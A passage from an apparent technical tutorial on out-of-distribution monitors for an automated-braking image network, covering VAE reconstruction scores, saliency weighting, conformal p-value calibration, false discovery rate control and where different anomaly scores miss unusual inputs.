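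Programmers can also change the weight by accident. Rybkin, Daniilidis and Levine (2020) point out in *Simple and Effective VAE Training with Calibrated Decoders* that common implementations average each term over its own dimensions instead of summing over them. The braking VAE has 150,528 input values and a code of 1,024 numbers. Averaging would divide the fit term by 150,528 and the KL term by only 1,024, which has the same effect as setting β to 147.

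Rybkin and colleagues avoid hand-tuning with the σ-VAE (sigma-VAE), which treats the decoder's variance $\sigma^2$ as unknown. For an input with $D$ values, the loss becomes

$$D\ln\sigma+\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+D_{\mathrm{KL}} .$$

Setting the derivative with respect to σ to zero gives $\sigma^2=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2/D$, the mean squared error per pixel. In practice, the program computes this average over the current training batch at every step, so the developer has nothing to tune. As reconstructions improve, σ shrinks and the squared error gains weight. If the mean squared error is 0.01, the weight is 50 instead of one half. Multiplying the last two terms by $\sigma^2$ shows that the σ-VAE acts like a VAE with $\beta=\sigma^2$. The paper's text gives $\sigma^2=\beta/2$, but its formulas imply $\sigma^2=\beta$.

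On pictures of house numbers, Rybkin and colleagues tried five values of β from 0.001 to 10, and 0.01 gave the best bound on the probability of the data. The σ-VAE settled at the equivalent of β = 0.006 in a single run and did slightly better. They recommend one σ for the whole image, because a separate σ for each pixel led the model to concentrate on the easiest pixels to predict. A single σ divides every score by the same number, which leaves the ranks unchanged, so it affects the monitor only through what the network learns.

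Better reconstructions do not always improve detection. Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos trained networks on six of the ten handwritten digits and used the other four as OOD inputs. The σ-VAE's weighting raised the AUROC of the reconstruction score from 0.852 to 0.879 with one reconstruction per image, but by only 0.001 with several. The same weighting lowered the AUROC of the distance to the centre of the predicted class from 0.874 to 0.803. They attribute this drop to the codes separating the classes less well. The σ-VAE is a sensible default for a reconstruction score, but this result is evidence against using it for a distance score on the same codes.

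### One reconstruction or several

A VAE draws its code at random, so the same frame gets a slightly different score each time, and a borderline frame may set off an alarm on one run but not on another. Averaging the scores of several reconstructions reduces this variation, but each reconstruction needs another pass through the decoder. Decoding the mean code $\mu$ instead of a random draw removes the variation.

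Averaging the squared errors of several reconstructions can give a different score from averaging the reconstructions first and then computing the squared error. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.7 and two reconstructions give 0.6 and 0.8. The average of the two squared errors is 0.01, but the average of the reconstructions is exactly 0.7, so its error is 0. The first score is higher because it also includes how much the reconstructions disagree.

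A monitor should score calibration images and new frames in the same way. If it averages ten scores for each new frame but uses one reconstruction for each calibration image, the new scores vary less than the calibration scores, and their ranks among the calibration scores are no longer reliable. Cai and Koutsoukos instead compare each reconstruction's score separately with the calibration scores, which gives several p-values for one frame.

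In the test on unknown digits, combining several such p-values raised the AUROC from 0.704 to 0.723 for a plain VAE and from 0.852 to 0.878 for a VAE trained with labels. Combining them made no difference with the σ-VAE's weighting. The gains are small at best, so a developer with little computing time can reasonably start with one reconstruction.

### Why fine detail raises the error

A limited code cannot record every detail of an image, and training tends to keep the details that most reduce the squared error across many images. Large areas such as sky and road take few numbers to describe, while leaves, lettering and sharp edges, which differ from one image to the next, take many. If the code does not record whether a pixel is black or white, and both are equally likely, the best guess under squared error is a grey of 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25. A patch of 400 such pixels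 adds 100 to the score, as much as an error of 0.05 on each of 40,000 pixels. The score therefore depends on how complicated an image is as well as how unfamiliar it is.

In one of Cai and Koutsoukos's braking runs, there was little rain and every frame was in-distribution. The p-values still fell about five seconds in, when the car passed a speed-limit sign that the VAE could not reconstruct accurately, and recovered once the sign was out of view. The Deep SVDD detector reacted less because it does not reconstruct the image.

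Calibration does not remove this weakness. If the calibration images include signs, some calibration scores will be high, and the share of false alarms can still match the threshold. But a frame with an unfamiliar car and a plain background then stands out only if its score exceeds those high scores.

### Weighting errors by their relevance

The sign probably had little influence on the estimated distance to the car ahead. Cai and Koutsoukos therefore weight each pixel's error by how much that pixel contributes to the monitored network's output. These weights form a saliency map, an image that is bright where the input matters most to the output. The monitor takes four steps for every frame:

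1. Compute a saliency map for the monitored network and this frame.
2. Divide the map by its sum, so that the weights $r_i$ add up to 1.
3. Rebuild the frame with the VAE.
4. Multiply each squared error by its weight and add up the results:

$$A_{r}(x)=\sum_i r_i\,(x_i-\hat{x}_i)^2 .$$

The calibration images go through the same steps. Cai and Koutsoukos also divide by the number of pixel values, which does not affect the ranking.

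For example, a four-pixel frame might show the car ahead in its third pixel and a road sign in its fourth, with pixel weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.75 and 0.05. If the squared errors are 0, 0, 0.01 and 0.25, most of the error is in the sign, and swapping the last two values puts most of it in the car. The plain score is 0.26 in both cases, but the weighted score is 0.02 when most of the error is in the sign and 0.188 when most of it is in the car.

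Cai and Koutsoukos tried two ways to compute the map. I-GOS searches for the parts of the image whose removal would change the output most. VisualBackProp works backwards through the network's layers and combines their activity into a full-resolution map. I-GOS took about 4.4 ms a frame and VisualBackProp about 1.4 ms. For Deep SVDD, which has no pixel errors to weight, they multiplied the image by the map and trained a new network on the result.

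Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos used a third method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the prediction among the units of each earlier layer in turn, according to their weights and activity, until every pixel has a share. Their score multiplies each pixel's error by its relevance before squaring, so doubling the relevance quadruples the pixel's contribution for the same error.

They tested it on braking with new data, 15,920 images for training and 3,980 for calibration. Each test used 50 OOD runs, and the rain and large-car tests also report false alarms among 50 in-distribution runs. Each cell gives the number of runs with five reconstructions per frame and then with ten:

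| OOD condition | Missed, plain | Missed, LRP | False alarms, plain | False alarms, LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain setting of 30 to 100 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 4, 3 |
| No training images at 15 to 45 m | 13, 11 | 3, 2 | not given | not given |
| Car ahead twice the normal size | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 4, 3 |

Weighting gave a large gain when training had left out a range of distances. Frames from that range have familiar roads and weather and differ mainly in the size of the car ahead. An error on so few pixels adds little to the total for the whole image, which probably explains why weighting helped. Rain changes the entire image, so the unweighted score already detected every rainy run, and weighting could only add false alarms.

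The fall from 13 misses to 3 is unlikely to be due to chance. The rise from 0 false alarms to 3 or 4 in 50 runs could be chance, but it could also reflect a real rate of 6 to 8%. The test where weighting helped most has no false alarm count, presumably because a normal braking run passes through the missing distances, so it cannot serve as an in-distribution run.

Results from the earlier rain experiment are less favourable. Cai and Koutsoukos ran the VAE with six detector settings, each on the same 108 in-distribution runs. The plain score produced four false alarms in total and the score weighted with I-GOS produced three, so weighting made little difference, although it was meant to reduce false alarms caused by irrelevant detail. They had tuned the settings for the plain score, which may have put the weighted score at a disadvantage. Weighting also delayed detection by 3.5 to 4.7 frames,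 or about 0.2 seconds. They consider the delay reasonable because the distance estimate is still good when the rain has only just passed the limit.

Taking the weights from the monitored network is also risky, because that network may be unreliable on an OOD input. If it fails to detect an unfamiliar obstacle, the obstacle gets a low weight and the monitor misses it too. For a safety monitor, it is therefore worth running the unweighted score alongside the weighted one.

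### Letting the predicted label shape the reconstruction

A plain autoencoder does not use labels. This is a disadvantage when an OOD input belongs to an unknown class but otherwise resembles the training data. For example, an unfamiliar digit consists of the same kinds of strokes as the familiar ones, so the decoder may be able to reconstruct it.

Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos changed the prior of the VAE to address this. They first train a predictor, which can be a classifier or a regression network, and then hold it fixed. A small additional network turns the prediction $c$ into a prior $p(z|c)$, and the KL term becomes

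$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q(z|x)\,\Vert\,p(z|c)\right).$$

Training pulls each code towards a region that depends on the prediction, instead of pulling all codes towards the same Gaussian. The braking VAE organises its codes by distance in this way, so the method also works for regression, unlike the distance to a class centre. The decoder receives only the code, so the label influences the reconstruction through what the encoder and decoder have learned.

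For the four unknown digits, this raised the AUROC from 0.704 to 0.852 with one reconstruction, and from 0.723 to 0.878 with several. When the OOD inputs were digits on coloured backgrounds or photographs of house numbers, both kinds of VAE had an AUROC of 1.000. Labels helped when the image style was familiar and only the class was new.

In *Inductive Conformal Out-of-distribution Detection based on Adversarial Autoencoders*, Cai, Ozdagli and colleagues (2021) give the predicted label directly to the decoder. Their encoder outputs a class and a code for the input's other features, such as slant and thickness. They replace the KL term with a second network trained to distinguish these codes from random draws from the prior, while the encoder learns to make the two indistinguishable. Training alternates between reconstruction, this adversarial training and ordinary classification.

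Suppose such a network was trained on 1s but not 7s. If it classifies a 7 as a 1, the decoder receives the label "1" and tends to draw a slanted 1. This reconstruction lacks the 7's top bar, which increases the error. Misclassified digits from the training classes also score higher for the same reason, which is useful if the alarm is meant to flag unreliable predictions.

With six known classes and four unknown ones, the average error over several reconstructions gave an AUROC of 0.943 for handwritten digits, 0.840 for house numbers and 0.692 for small photographs of animals and vehicles. Classification accuracy on the known classes fell in the same order, from 99.5% to 97.2% to 90.1%. More misclassified known inputs may explain part of the decline in AUROC, although photographs are also harder to reconstruct. Weighting the errors by saliency lowered all three AUROCs by 0.003 to 0.011, so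 its success in the braking test did not extend to unknown classes.

A simpler way to use labels is to train a separate autoencoder for each class, as in one of the scores in *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025). A monitor could then compute the error with the autoencoder for the predicted class. Each autoencoder trains only on its own class, so it doesn't learn to reconstruct the others, but it also has less training data, which is a serious limitation for rare classes.

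## Calibrating a score on held-out data

Deep SVDD distances and reconstruction errors come in arbitrary units. Calibration turns either one into a p-value, and the steps are the same for both:

1. Shuffle the in-distribution data and split them into a proper training set and a calibration set.
2. Fit the scoring model on the proper training set and leave it unchanged from then on.
3. Score every input in the calibration set.
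4. Sort the $n$ calibration scores $\alpha_1,\ldots,\alpha_n$ and store them.
5. For a new input with score $\alpha$, compute the p-value $p=(1+\#\{i:\alpha_i\ge\alpha\})/(n+1)$.

6. Raise an alarm if $p\le\varepsilon$.

Only the last two steps run during operation, and the look-up in a sorted list of 2,040 scores takes about eleven comparisons.

If $\varepsilon$ is fixed, the monitor needs only one of the calibration scores. Let $k$ be the whole part of $\varepsilon(n+1)$. The p-value is at or below $\varepsilon$ exactly when the new score is higher than the $k$-th highest calibration score. With the nine scores from the first example (0.8 to 3.5) and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, $k$ is 2, so the monitor raises an alarm for any score above 2.6. With 2,040 scores and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $k$ is 102.

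### Why false alarms stay at or below ε

Suppose the new input is in-distribution and exchangeable with the $n$ calibration inputs. Each of the $n+1$ scores has a rank, which is the number of scores at least as high, including itself. The new score's rank is the numerator of its p-value, so the monitor raises an alarm when that rank is at most $k$.

At most $k$ scores in the list can have a rank of at most $k$. All the scores with such a rank are at least as high as the lowest of them, so the lowest one's rank is at least the number of these scores. Its rank is also at most $k$, so there are at most $k$ of these scores.

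Exchangeability gives each of the $n+1$ inputs the same probability of landing in the group. These probabilities add up to the group's expected size, which is at most $k$. Each one is therefore at most

$$\frac{k}{n+1}\le\varepsilon,$$

and this includes the probability of a false alarm. If no two scores tie, the group has exactly $k$ members and the probability is exactly $k/(n+1)$. Ties can only make false alarms rarer, and adding a little random noise to the scores removes them.

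The proof holds for a score of any quality, but the score must be fixed before calibration. A developer may use the proper training set in any way to build the score, but may not use the calibration set for this. Training ten networks and keeping the one with the lowest calibration scores breaks this rule, because the selection biases those scores low compared with the scores of new inputs. The random draws in a VAE do not break the guarantee if the monitor makes them independently and in the same way for every input.

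Cai and Koutsoukos leave out the 1 added to both the numerator and denominator of the p-value, which breaks the guarantee because the p-value can then be 0. Without ties, an in-distribution input gets a p-value of 0 with probability $1/(n+1)$, so the false alarm rate is at least that high however small ε is. With nine calibration scores, the rate is at least 10% even with ε = 0.01. With 2,040 scores, the excess matters only for thresholds below about 0.0005, but a p-value of 0 also causes trouble when a monitor multiplies evidence from several p-values. One formula in their 2022 paper divides by the size of the whole dataset, which would cap every p-value in the braking experiment at 0.2. Their algorithm listings divide by the number of calibration scores, which must be what they meant.

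### Why raw gaps between scores are not comparable

Squaring does not change the order of non-negative numbers, so a distance and its square always give the same p-values. Suppose the calibration distances are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a new input has a distance of 6. Squaring increases the gap between the new score and the highest calibration score from 2 (6 − 4) to 20 (36 − 16), but the p-value is 1/5 in both cases.

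A histogram in which OOD inputs lie far to the right of ordinary ones is weak evidence that one score is better than another, because changing a score's units can widen or narrow the gap. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, point out that p-values have the same interpretation whatever the score. A fair comparison of a Deep SVDD distance with a reconstruction error would, for example, count how many OOD inputs receive a p-value of at most 0.05 under each score. Unlike changing units, replacing plain distance with Mahalanobis distance reorders the inputs and so changes the p-values.

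### The false alarm rate for one calibration set

The proof averages over both the new input and the calibration set, but a developer has only one calibration set and uses it for months. If that set happens to contain unusually few high scores, the alarm threshold is too low, and the false alarm rate stays above ε for as long as the monitor uses the set.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe how large this effect is. When the scores are continuous and the inputs are independent, the false alarm rate for a given calibration set is a random draw from the distribution

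$$\text{Beta}(k,\;n+1-k).$$

The reason is that each score can be replaced by the probability that a new in-distribution input scores higher. For independent continuous scores, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The alarm threshold is the $k$-th highest calibration score, so the false alarm rate is the $k$-th smallest of $n$ such numbers, which has this Beta distribution. Its mean is $q=k/(n+1)$ and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{q(1-q)/(n+2)}$. For ε = 0.05 this gives:

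| Calibration scores | $k$ | Mean false alarm rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1 | 5.0% | 4.8 points |
| 127 | 6 | 4.7% | 1.9 points |
| 2,040 | 102 | 5.0% | 0.5 points |
| 10,000 | 500 | 5.0% | 0.2 points |

With 127 held-out scores, the mean false-alarm rate is below 5% because $0.05\times128=6.4$, which has to be rounded down to 6. Even so, there is about a 22% chance that the actual rate for a particular set of scores is above 6%. With 2,040 scores, that chance is about 2%.

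Novello and colleagues checked the formula on photographs of house numbers. They made 53 calibration sets of 10,000 images each and, for each set, measured the false alarm rate at ε = 0.1 on the more than 520,000 images outside that set. A Beta distribution fitted to the 53 rates was very close to the predicted one.

Smaller thresholds ε need more calibration data. The standard deviation of the true false-alarm rate, relative to its mean, is roughly $1/\sqrt{n\varepsilon}$, so keeping it near 10% takes about 2,000 calibration scores at ε = 0.05 and 10,000 at ε = 0.01. Bates and colleagues note that with 1,600 scores and ε = 0.01, a true rate above 1.5% is quite possible.

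A developer who wants assurance about one particular calibration set can use a stricter threshold. In the braking example, raising an alarm only above the 89th highest calibration score, instead of the 102nd, gives a better than 90% chance that the true rate is at most 5%. Bates and colleagues also derive corrections that work for every ε at once. With 1,000 calibration scores and 90% confidence, one correction raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to about 0.0046. It also raises the p-values of OOD inputs, so the monitor detects fewer of them.

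### What breaks the guarantee, and how to notice

The best way to check the calibration is to record new data under conditions that should count as in-distribution, such as new drives in light rain, and compute their p-values. If the calibration works, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about a tenth in each interval of width 0.1.

With 2,040 calibration scores and 2,000 independent new inputs, the share of p-values at or below 0.05 has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so a share between 3.6% and 6.4% is normal. Standard statistical tests can exaggerate such deviations because they assume independent p-values, and these all depend on the same calibration set. For example, Bates and colleagues show that Fisher's combination test, which adds up $-2\ln p$ over all inputs, wrongly rejects 20.5% of large in-distribution batches at a nominal error rate of 5% when the batches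 are three times the size of the calibration set. They also give a corrected version. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* extends such tests to batches that may contain a tolerated share of OOD inputs. One of its tests counts the p-values above a cut-off and signals contamination when there are too few.

Calibrating a monitor on the training images can produce too many false alarms, because the model was fitted to those images. Suppose 5% of the training images have a reconstruction error above 10, but 15% of new in-distribution images do. A monitor with its threshold set at 10 would then raise three times as many false alarms as intended. The p-values cluster near 0 on fresh recordings and also on held-out images from the original drives. The clustering on held-out images distinguishes this fault from the problems with video and drift described below.

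**OOD inputs in the calibration set.** Nobody checks thousands of images perfectly, so a few frames of heavy rain may end up in the calibration set. This usually makes false alarms rarer. With 999 calibration images and ε = 0.01, $k$ is 10. If ten of the images are OOD and have the ten highest scores, a new input must outscore at least one of them to raise an alarm. False alarms almost disappear, but so do alarms for any OOD input less extreme than those ten.

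Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) proved in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* that the average false alarm rate stays below ε despite contamination if the OOD calibration inputs tend to score higher than the rest. If they tend to score lower, as house numbers did with one of the VAEs in the last section, the rate can exceed ε, but only slightly. Their bound implies that with 5% contamination and an ε of 0.05, the rate is at most about 5.3%. The main harm from contamination is therefore missed detections.

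They measured this cost with small photographs as the in-distribution data and six other image collections as the OOD data, at ε = 0.01. The training and calibration sets both contained 1%, 3% or 5% OOD images, and each cell gives the results in that order. Detections are relative to those with the uncleaned calibration set:

| Calibration set | False alarm rate | Relative detections |
|---|---|---|
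| Uncleaned | 0.8%, 0.5%, 0.4% | 1, 1, 1 |
| Highest scores deleted | 1.7%, 2.7%, 3.6% | 1.66, 2.79, 4.16 |
| 50 highest scores checked by hand | 1.0%, 1.0%, 0.8% | 1.17, 1.52, 1.79 |
| All OOD images removed | 1.0%, 1.0%, 0.9% | 1.17, 1.55, 1.96 |

Deleting the highest-scoring images without looking at them also removes unusual in-distribution images, which lowers the threshold too far. This is the only reason the method seems to detect the most. Looking at the 50 highest-scoring images and removing only the out-of-distribution ones worked almost as well as a perfect clean-up when contamination was low. This takes perhaps an hour and is worth doing for any monitor. Checking 50 random images and calibrating on those alone was useless here, because the p-value could never fall below 1/51.

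On fresh in-distribution recordings, this fault produces too few p-values near 0. An operator may easily mistake this for good performance, since the false alarm rate is below the nominal rate.

**Near-duplicate video frames.** Cai and Koutsoukos shuffle the frames before the split, which makes the calibration images comparable to the training images. But for a monitor, they should be comparable to frames from a new drive. Suppose a developer shuffles consecutive frames and puts 80% into the proper training set. There is then a 96% chance that at least one of the two frames adjacent to a calibration frame is in the training set. The calibration frame's score is therefore almost a training score, and using it is nearly the same as calibrating on the training data.

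Held-out frames from the original drives also have near-duplicates in the training set, so their p-values look evenly spread and do not reveal the problem. The p-values for new drives pile up near 0. They also clump by drive, with almost all of them low in some drives and almost all high in others.

The remedy is to split by drive, so that all frames from one drive go to the same side. This removes the duplicates across the split, but there may be little independent data. If 2,040 calibration frames come from 20 drives, they are closer to 20 independent draws than to 2,040, and the standard deviations in the table above are far too small. Recording more drives therefore improves calibration more than recording longer ones. A developer who wanted the proof to hold exactly could take one random frame from each drive, for both calibration and testing, but with 20 calibration drives the smallest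 possible p-value would be 1/21.

Inputs can drift away from the calibration distribution when a camera lens gets dirty, the season changes, or the car moves to another city. If the scores rise, the p-values move towards 0. With drift, unlike a bad split, drives recorded soon after calibration look normal and later ones do not. Drift can also lower the scores. A slightly blurred lens removes fine detail that an autoencoder reconstructs poorly, so the reconstruction error may drop and the p-values may cluster near 1. The monitor then raises fewer false alarms but misses more OOD inputs.

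Whether drift is a fault depends on the purpose of the monitor. If the network has not been tested in the new conditions, the alarms are correct. If it has, the developer can recalibrate on recent data or reweight the old calibration set. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Beyond Validity*, describe the weighted version, in which each calibration input counts in proportion to how much more common such inputs have become:

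$$p^w=\frac{w(x)+\sum_{i:\,\alpha_i\ge\alpha}w(x_i)}{w(x)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(x_i)} .$$

Suppose 900 of 1,000 calibration images show daytime and 100 show night, but the car now drives equally often in both. Night images get a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and day images 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. A night frame that scores above every calibration image gets a p-value of 5/1,005, or about 0.005, instead of the unweighted 0.001. By a common formula for effective sample size, the 1,000 weighted images are equivalent to about 360 unweighted ones. Weighting controls false alarms if the weights are correct, but the developer has to estimate them. It cannot correct for conditions missing from the calibration set, such as snow.

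### When data are scarce

With only 200 images, a developer faces an awkward choice. Setting aside 100 for calibration leaves too few to train a good model, while setting aside 20 makes the p-values coarse. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2024), in *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors*, avoid a permanent split by letting each image serve both purposes. The cross-conformal version works like this:

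1. Divide the 200 images into ten groups of 20.
2. Train ten models, each on the 180 images outside one group.
3. Score each image with the model that was trained without it, and pool the 200 scores.
4. Score a new input with a final model trained on all 200 images, or take the median of its scores from the ten models.
5. Compute the p-value from the pooled scores as usual.

The smallest p-value is now 1/201, and each of the ten models is trained on 180 images. The leave-one-out version puts each image in its own group, so it requires 200 models. The bootstrap version draws random samples with replacement and scores the images left out of each sample.

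Using the median takes more time during operation because every model has to score every input. Ten Deep SVDD networks run one after another would take about 24 ms per frame, based on the 2.4 ms per network measured in the braking experiment. This fits within the 50 ms between frames, but ten VAEs with five samples each would take about 150 ms, which is too long.

The 2024 paper states that the guarantees of the single split carry over. The proof by ranks does not show this, because it requires one fixed function to produce all the scores, and here different models score different inputs. In their later paper, Hennhöfer and Preisach write more cautiously that resampling does not automatically preserve validity. The difference is probably small for detectors that barely change when the training data change a little. Hennhöfer and Preisach tested the method with three classical detectors of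 this kind on ten benchmark datasets and reported improvements over the single split.

Pooling scores is harder with neural networks. Two Deep SVDD networks trained from different starting weights have different centres and may have outputs on different scales, so pooling their distances can be like mixing metres and feet. Reconstruction errors are safer to pool because they are all in units of pixel brightness. With either score, a neural network's cross-conformal p-value is best treated as approximate until fresh recordings confirm the false alarm rate.

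### Screening many inputs at once

A live monitor judges each frame as it arrives, but an engineer may also search a day's recordings for unusual frames. In that search, false alarms can outnumber the OOD frames found. If 100 of 10,000 frames are OOD, a threshold of 0.05 produces about 495 false alarms, so 83% of the flagged frames are ordinary even if the monitor catches all 100 OOD frames.

The false discovery rate is the expected share of ordinary inputs among those flagged. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps this rate at or below a chosen level $a$. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $j$ for which the $j$-th smallest is at most $aj/m$, and flags the inputs with the $j$ smallest p-values. With $a=0.1$ and p-values of 0.01, 0.03, 0.2 and 0.6, the limits are 0.025, 0.05, 0.075 and 0.1, so the procedure flags the first two inputs.

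The original proof assumed independent p-values. Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure still works when the p-values share a calibration set, because sharing it makes them rise and fall together, a kind of dependence that doesn't invalidate the procedure. Their result requires the ordinary inputs to be independent, so it suits a batch of separate images better than consecutive video frames.

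The false discovery rate is again an average, and the share of false alarms among the flagged inputs can be much higher in a particular batch. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) gives an upper bound on this share that holds at every threshold simultaneously with, say, 90% probability. The bound can be computed because the joint distribution of the p-values of ordinary inputs depends only on the numbers of calibration and test inputs, so a computer can simulate it without any information about the images. An engineer can therefore choose the threshold after seeing the results, a choice that would invalidate the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee.

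Unusual frames often occur together, for example during one rain shower. *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2026) therefore gives more weight to inputs from times or places where OOD inputs seem common. To control the false discovery rate, the method pairs every test input with an extra in-distribution input and applies the same weight to both. This requires a further set of in-distribution data as large as the test batch.

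### Why valid p-values may still find little

A monitor must detect anomalies as well as control false alarms, since one that never raises an alarm has no false alarms. Hennhöfer and Preisach studied how many anomalies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can find, and some of the limits are severe.

With 1,000 calibration scores, a batch of 1,000 inputs and a false discovery rate of 10%, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001. The procedure can flag $j$ inputs only if the $j$-th smallest p-value is at most $0.1j/1{,}000$, so $j$ must be at least 10. If the batch contains ten anomalies and all of them score above every calibration input, the procedure flags all ten. If it contains only five such anomalies, the procedure flags on average 3.1% of them, because it can flag them only when enough ordinary inputs also have tiny p-values. A better score cannot raise this figure, but increasing the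 calibration set to 1,999 scores raises it to 100%.

In other cases the score is the limiting factor. Hennhöfer and Preisach simulated two scores with the same AUROC of 0.9 and batches with 5% anomalies. With 1,000 calibration scores, the procedure found 49.5% of the anomalies with one score and 0.02% with the other. The first score gave many anomalies extremely high values, while the second ranked most anomalies fairly high but few at the very top. The AUROC averages over all thresholds, but screening uses only the strictest ones. More calibration data would have helped the second score little, because even exact p-values found only 0.1% of the anomalies.

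Detection also depends on which calibration set is drawn. For a score with an AUROC of 0.99 and batches with 2% anomalies, the procedure found 43% of the anomalies on average with 1,000 calibration scores, but it found less than about 10% for a tenth of the calibration sets and more than about 70% for another tenth. Corrections that protect against an unlucky calibration set can greatly reduce detection at this size. In a related simulation, one of the corrections by Bates and colleagues, set to 90% confidence, reduced detection from 55.7% to 0.1% with 1,000 calibration scores, but only from 60.8% to 48.1% with 5,000.

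The limit on $j$ does not apply to a live monitor with a fixed threshold, which needs only $1/(n+1)\le\varepsilon$. But at a small $\varepsilon$ the monitor can still detect only the OOD inputs that score above almost all in-distribution ones, so its developer should measure detection at the chosen threshold as well as the AUROC.

Developers can use an existing package instead of programming these methods themselves. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) presents nonconform, which computes conformal p-values from a single split or by resampling, includes methods for shifted data and controls the false discovery rate. It works with the Python libraries scikit-learn and PyOD and with custom detectors, so a developer can connect a Deep SVDD network or an autoencoder. Developers still have to split the data by drive and keep OOD images out of the calibration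 set.

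## Which unusual inputs each score misses, and what combining them recovers

Calibration gives both scores the same false alarm rate, but they can still detect entirely different OOD inputs. The distance between codes misses whatever the encoder discards, while reconstruction error misses any change that the autoencoder can reproduce.

### A worked example with two directions

In an invented example, familiar inputs are pairs $(x_1, x_2)$ of independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and standard deviations 3 and 0.5, respectively. A linear autoencoder with a one-number code has the lowest average reconstruction error when it stores $x_1$, which varies more, and rebuilds every input as $(x_1, 0)$. The squared distance between the code and its mean is then $x_1^2$, and the reconstruction error is $x_2^2$.

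With plenty of calibration data and ε = 0.01, each score sets off an alarm when its own coordinate is more than 2.58 standard deviations from 0. The thresholds are 59.7 for the squared distance and 1.66 for the error.

| Input | Squared distance in the code | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| (12, 0) | 144, alarm | 0, no alarm |
| (0, 3) | 0, no alarm | 9, alarm |

The input (12, 0) varies in the same way as the training data but much further, like a scene much brighter than any in the training data. The input (0, 3) breaks a regularity that all the training data share. The first is four standard deviations from the mean and the second is six, but each gets the lowest possible value of one of the two scores. Its p-value under that score is therefore 1, however large the calibration set.

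Both scores miss some inputs. Suppose the familiar inputs form two equal groups centred at $x_1=-6$ and $x_1=6$, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group, and $x_2$ varies as before. The autoencoder still stores $x_1$, and the overall mean is still (0, 0). There are no familiar inputs near (0, 0), yet an input there has zero distance and zero reconstruction error. Measuring distance to class centres instead detects it, because it is six standard deviations from each centre. *Multi-Class Deep SVDD* (2023) extends Deep SVDD to astronomical data with several known categories of normal object.

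A single group can contain gaps too. *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* (2023) plots the outputs of a Deep SVDD network and finds a large empty space inside its sphere. An OOD input that lands there can score lower than ordinary inputs near the edge. One remedy is to estimate the density of the codes instead of measuring their distance from a point. *Modeling Normal Is All You Need* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.74 for such a density and 0.43 for reconstruction error on difficult anomalies from industrial systems.

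### When distance and reconstruction error coincide

The distance in this example uses an autoencoder's code, which keeps the direction with the most variation. Deep SVDD trains its representation to make distances small, and this can reverse the choice of direction. Consider a linear map $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ with its centre at 0, and require $w_1^2+w_2^2=1$ so that it cannot collapse. For the single group of inputs, the mean squared distance is

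$$9w_1^2+0.25w_2^2=0.25+8.75w_1^2 .$$

This is smallest when $w_1=0$, so the trained map outputs $x_2$ or $-x_2$. The squared distance is then $x_2^2$, which equals the reconstruction error. It catches (0, 3) and misses (12, 0), while the distance in the code does the opposite.

The same holds in more dimensions. *Graph-Embedded Subspace Support Vector Data Description* (Sohrab, Iosifidis and colleagues, 2021) finds the best linear map for enclosing the data by keeping the directions with the smallest values of a variance-like criterion. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance, maximises the same kind of criterion. A linear autoencoder learns the PCA directions, so the distance-minimising map keeps the directions that the autoencoder discards. If inputs have $n$ numbers and the code has $d$, a distance-minimising map with $n-d$ orthogonal outputs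 reproduces the whole reconstruction error.

With fewer outputs, the map covers only part of that error. If we add a third coordinate $x_3$ with a standard deviation of 0.6, a map with one output still uses only $x_2$ and misses any change in $x_3$, while the reconstruction error includes both. Klüttermann, Katzke and Müller (2025), in *Unsupervised Surrogate Anomaly Detection*, give a similar warning about neural networks trained to output a single constant. In the worst case, such a network constrains only one feature and so misses more anomalies. They therefore combine the scores of many independently trained networks.

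A deep network does not necessarily follow the linear result. Deep SVDD has no unit-length constraint, so the network can reduce distances by shrinking all its outputs. It can also learn any curved function that is nearly constant on the training data, and the training loss does not determine that function's values elsewhere. Training also starts from an autoencoder's encoder, which stores high-variance features, and may stop before the network has discarded them. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) describes the choice of a constraint against collapse as a recurring question, and that choice also affects which features the network keeps.

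A developer therefore cannot tell from the name "Deep SVDD" whether the monitor will catch inputs like (12, 0), inputs like (0, 3), or both. The developer can also use the damaged-image test for collapse to check this, by both making held-out images much brighter, which exaggerates a familiar variation, and shuffling their blocks, which breaks a regularity. If only one kind of change raises the distance, the network probably covers only one kind of direction.

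### Distances that cover every direction

Unlike either distance above, the Mahalanobis distance on the complete input catches both unusual inputs in the example. Its square is $x_1^2/9+x_2^2/0.25$, which gives 16 for (12, 0) and 36 for (0, 3), both above the 1% threshold of 9.2.

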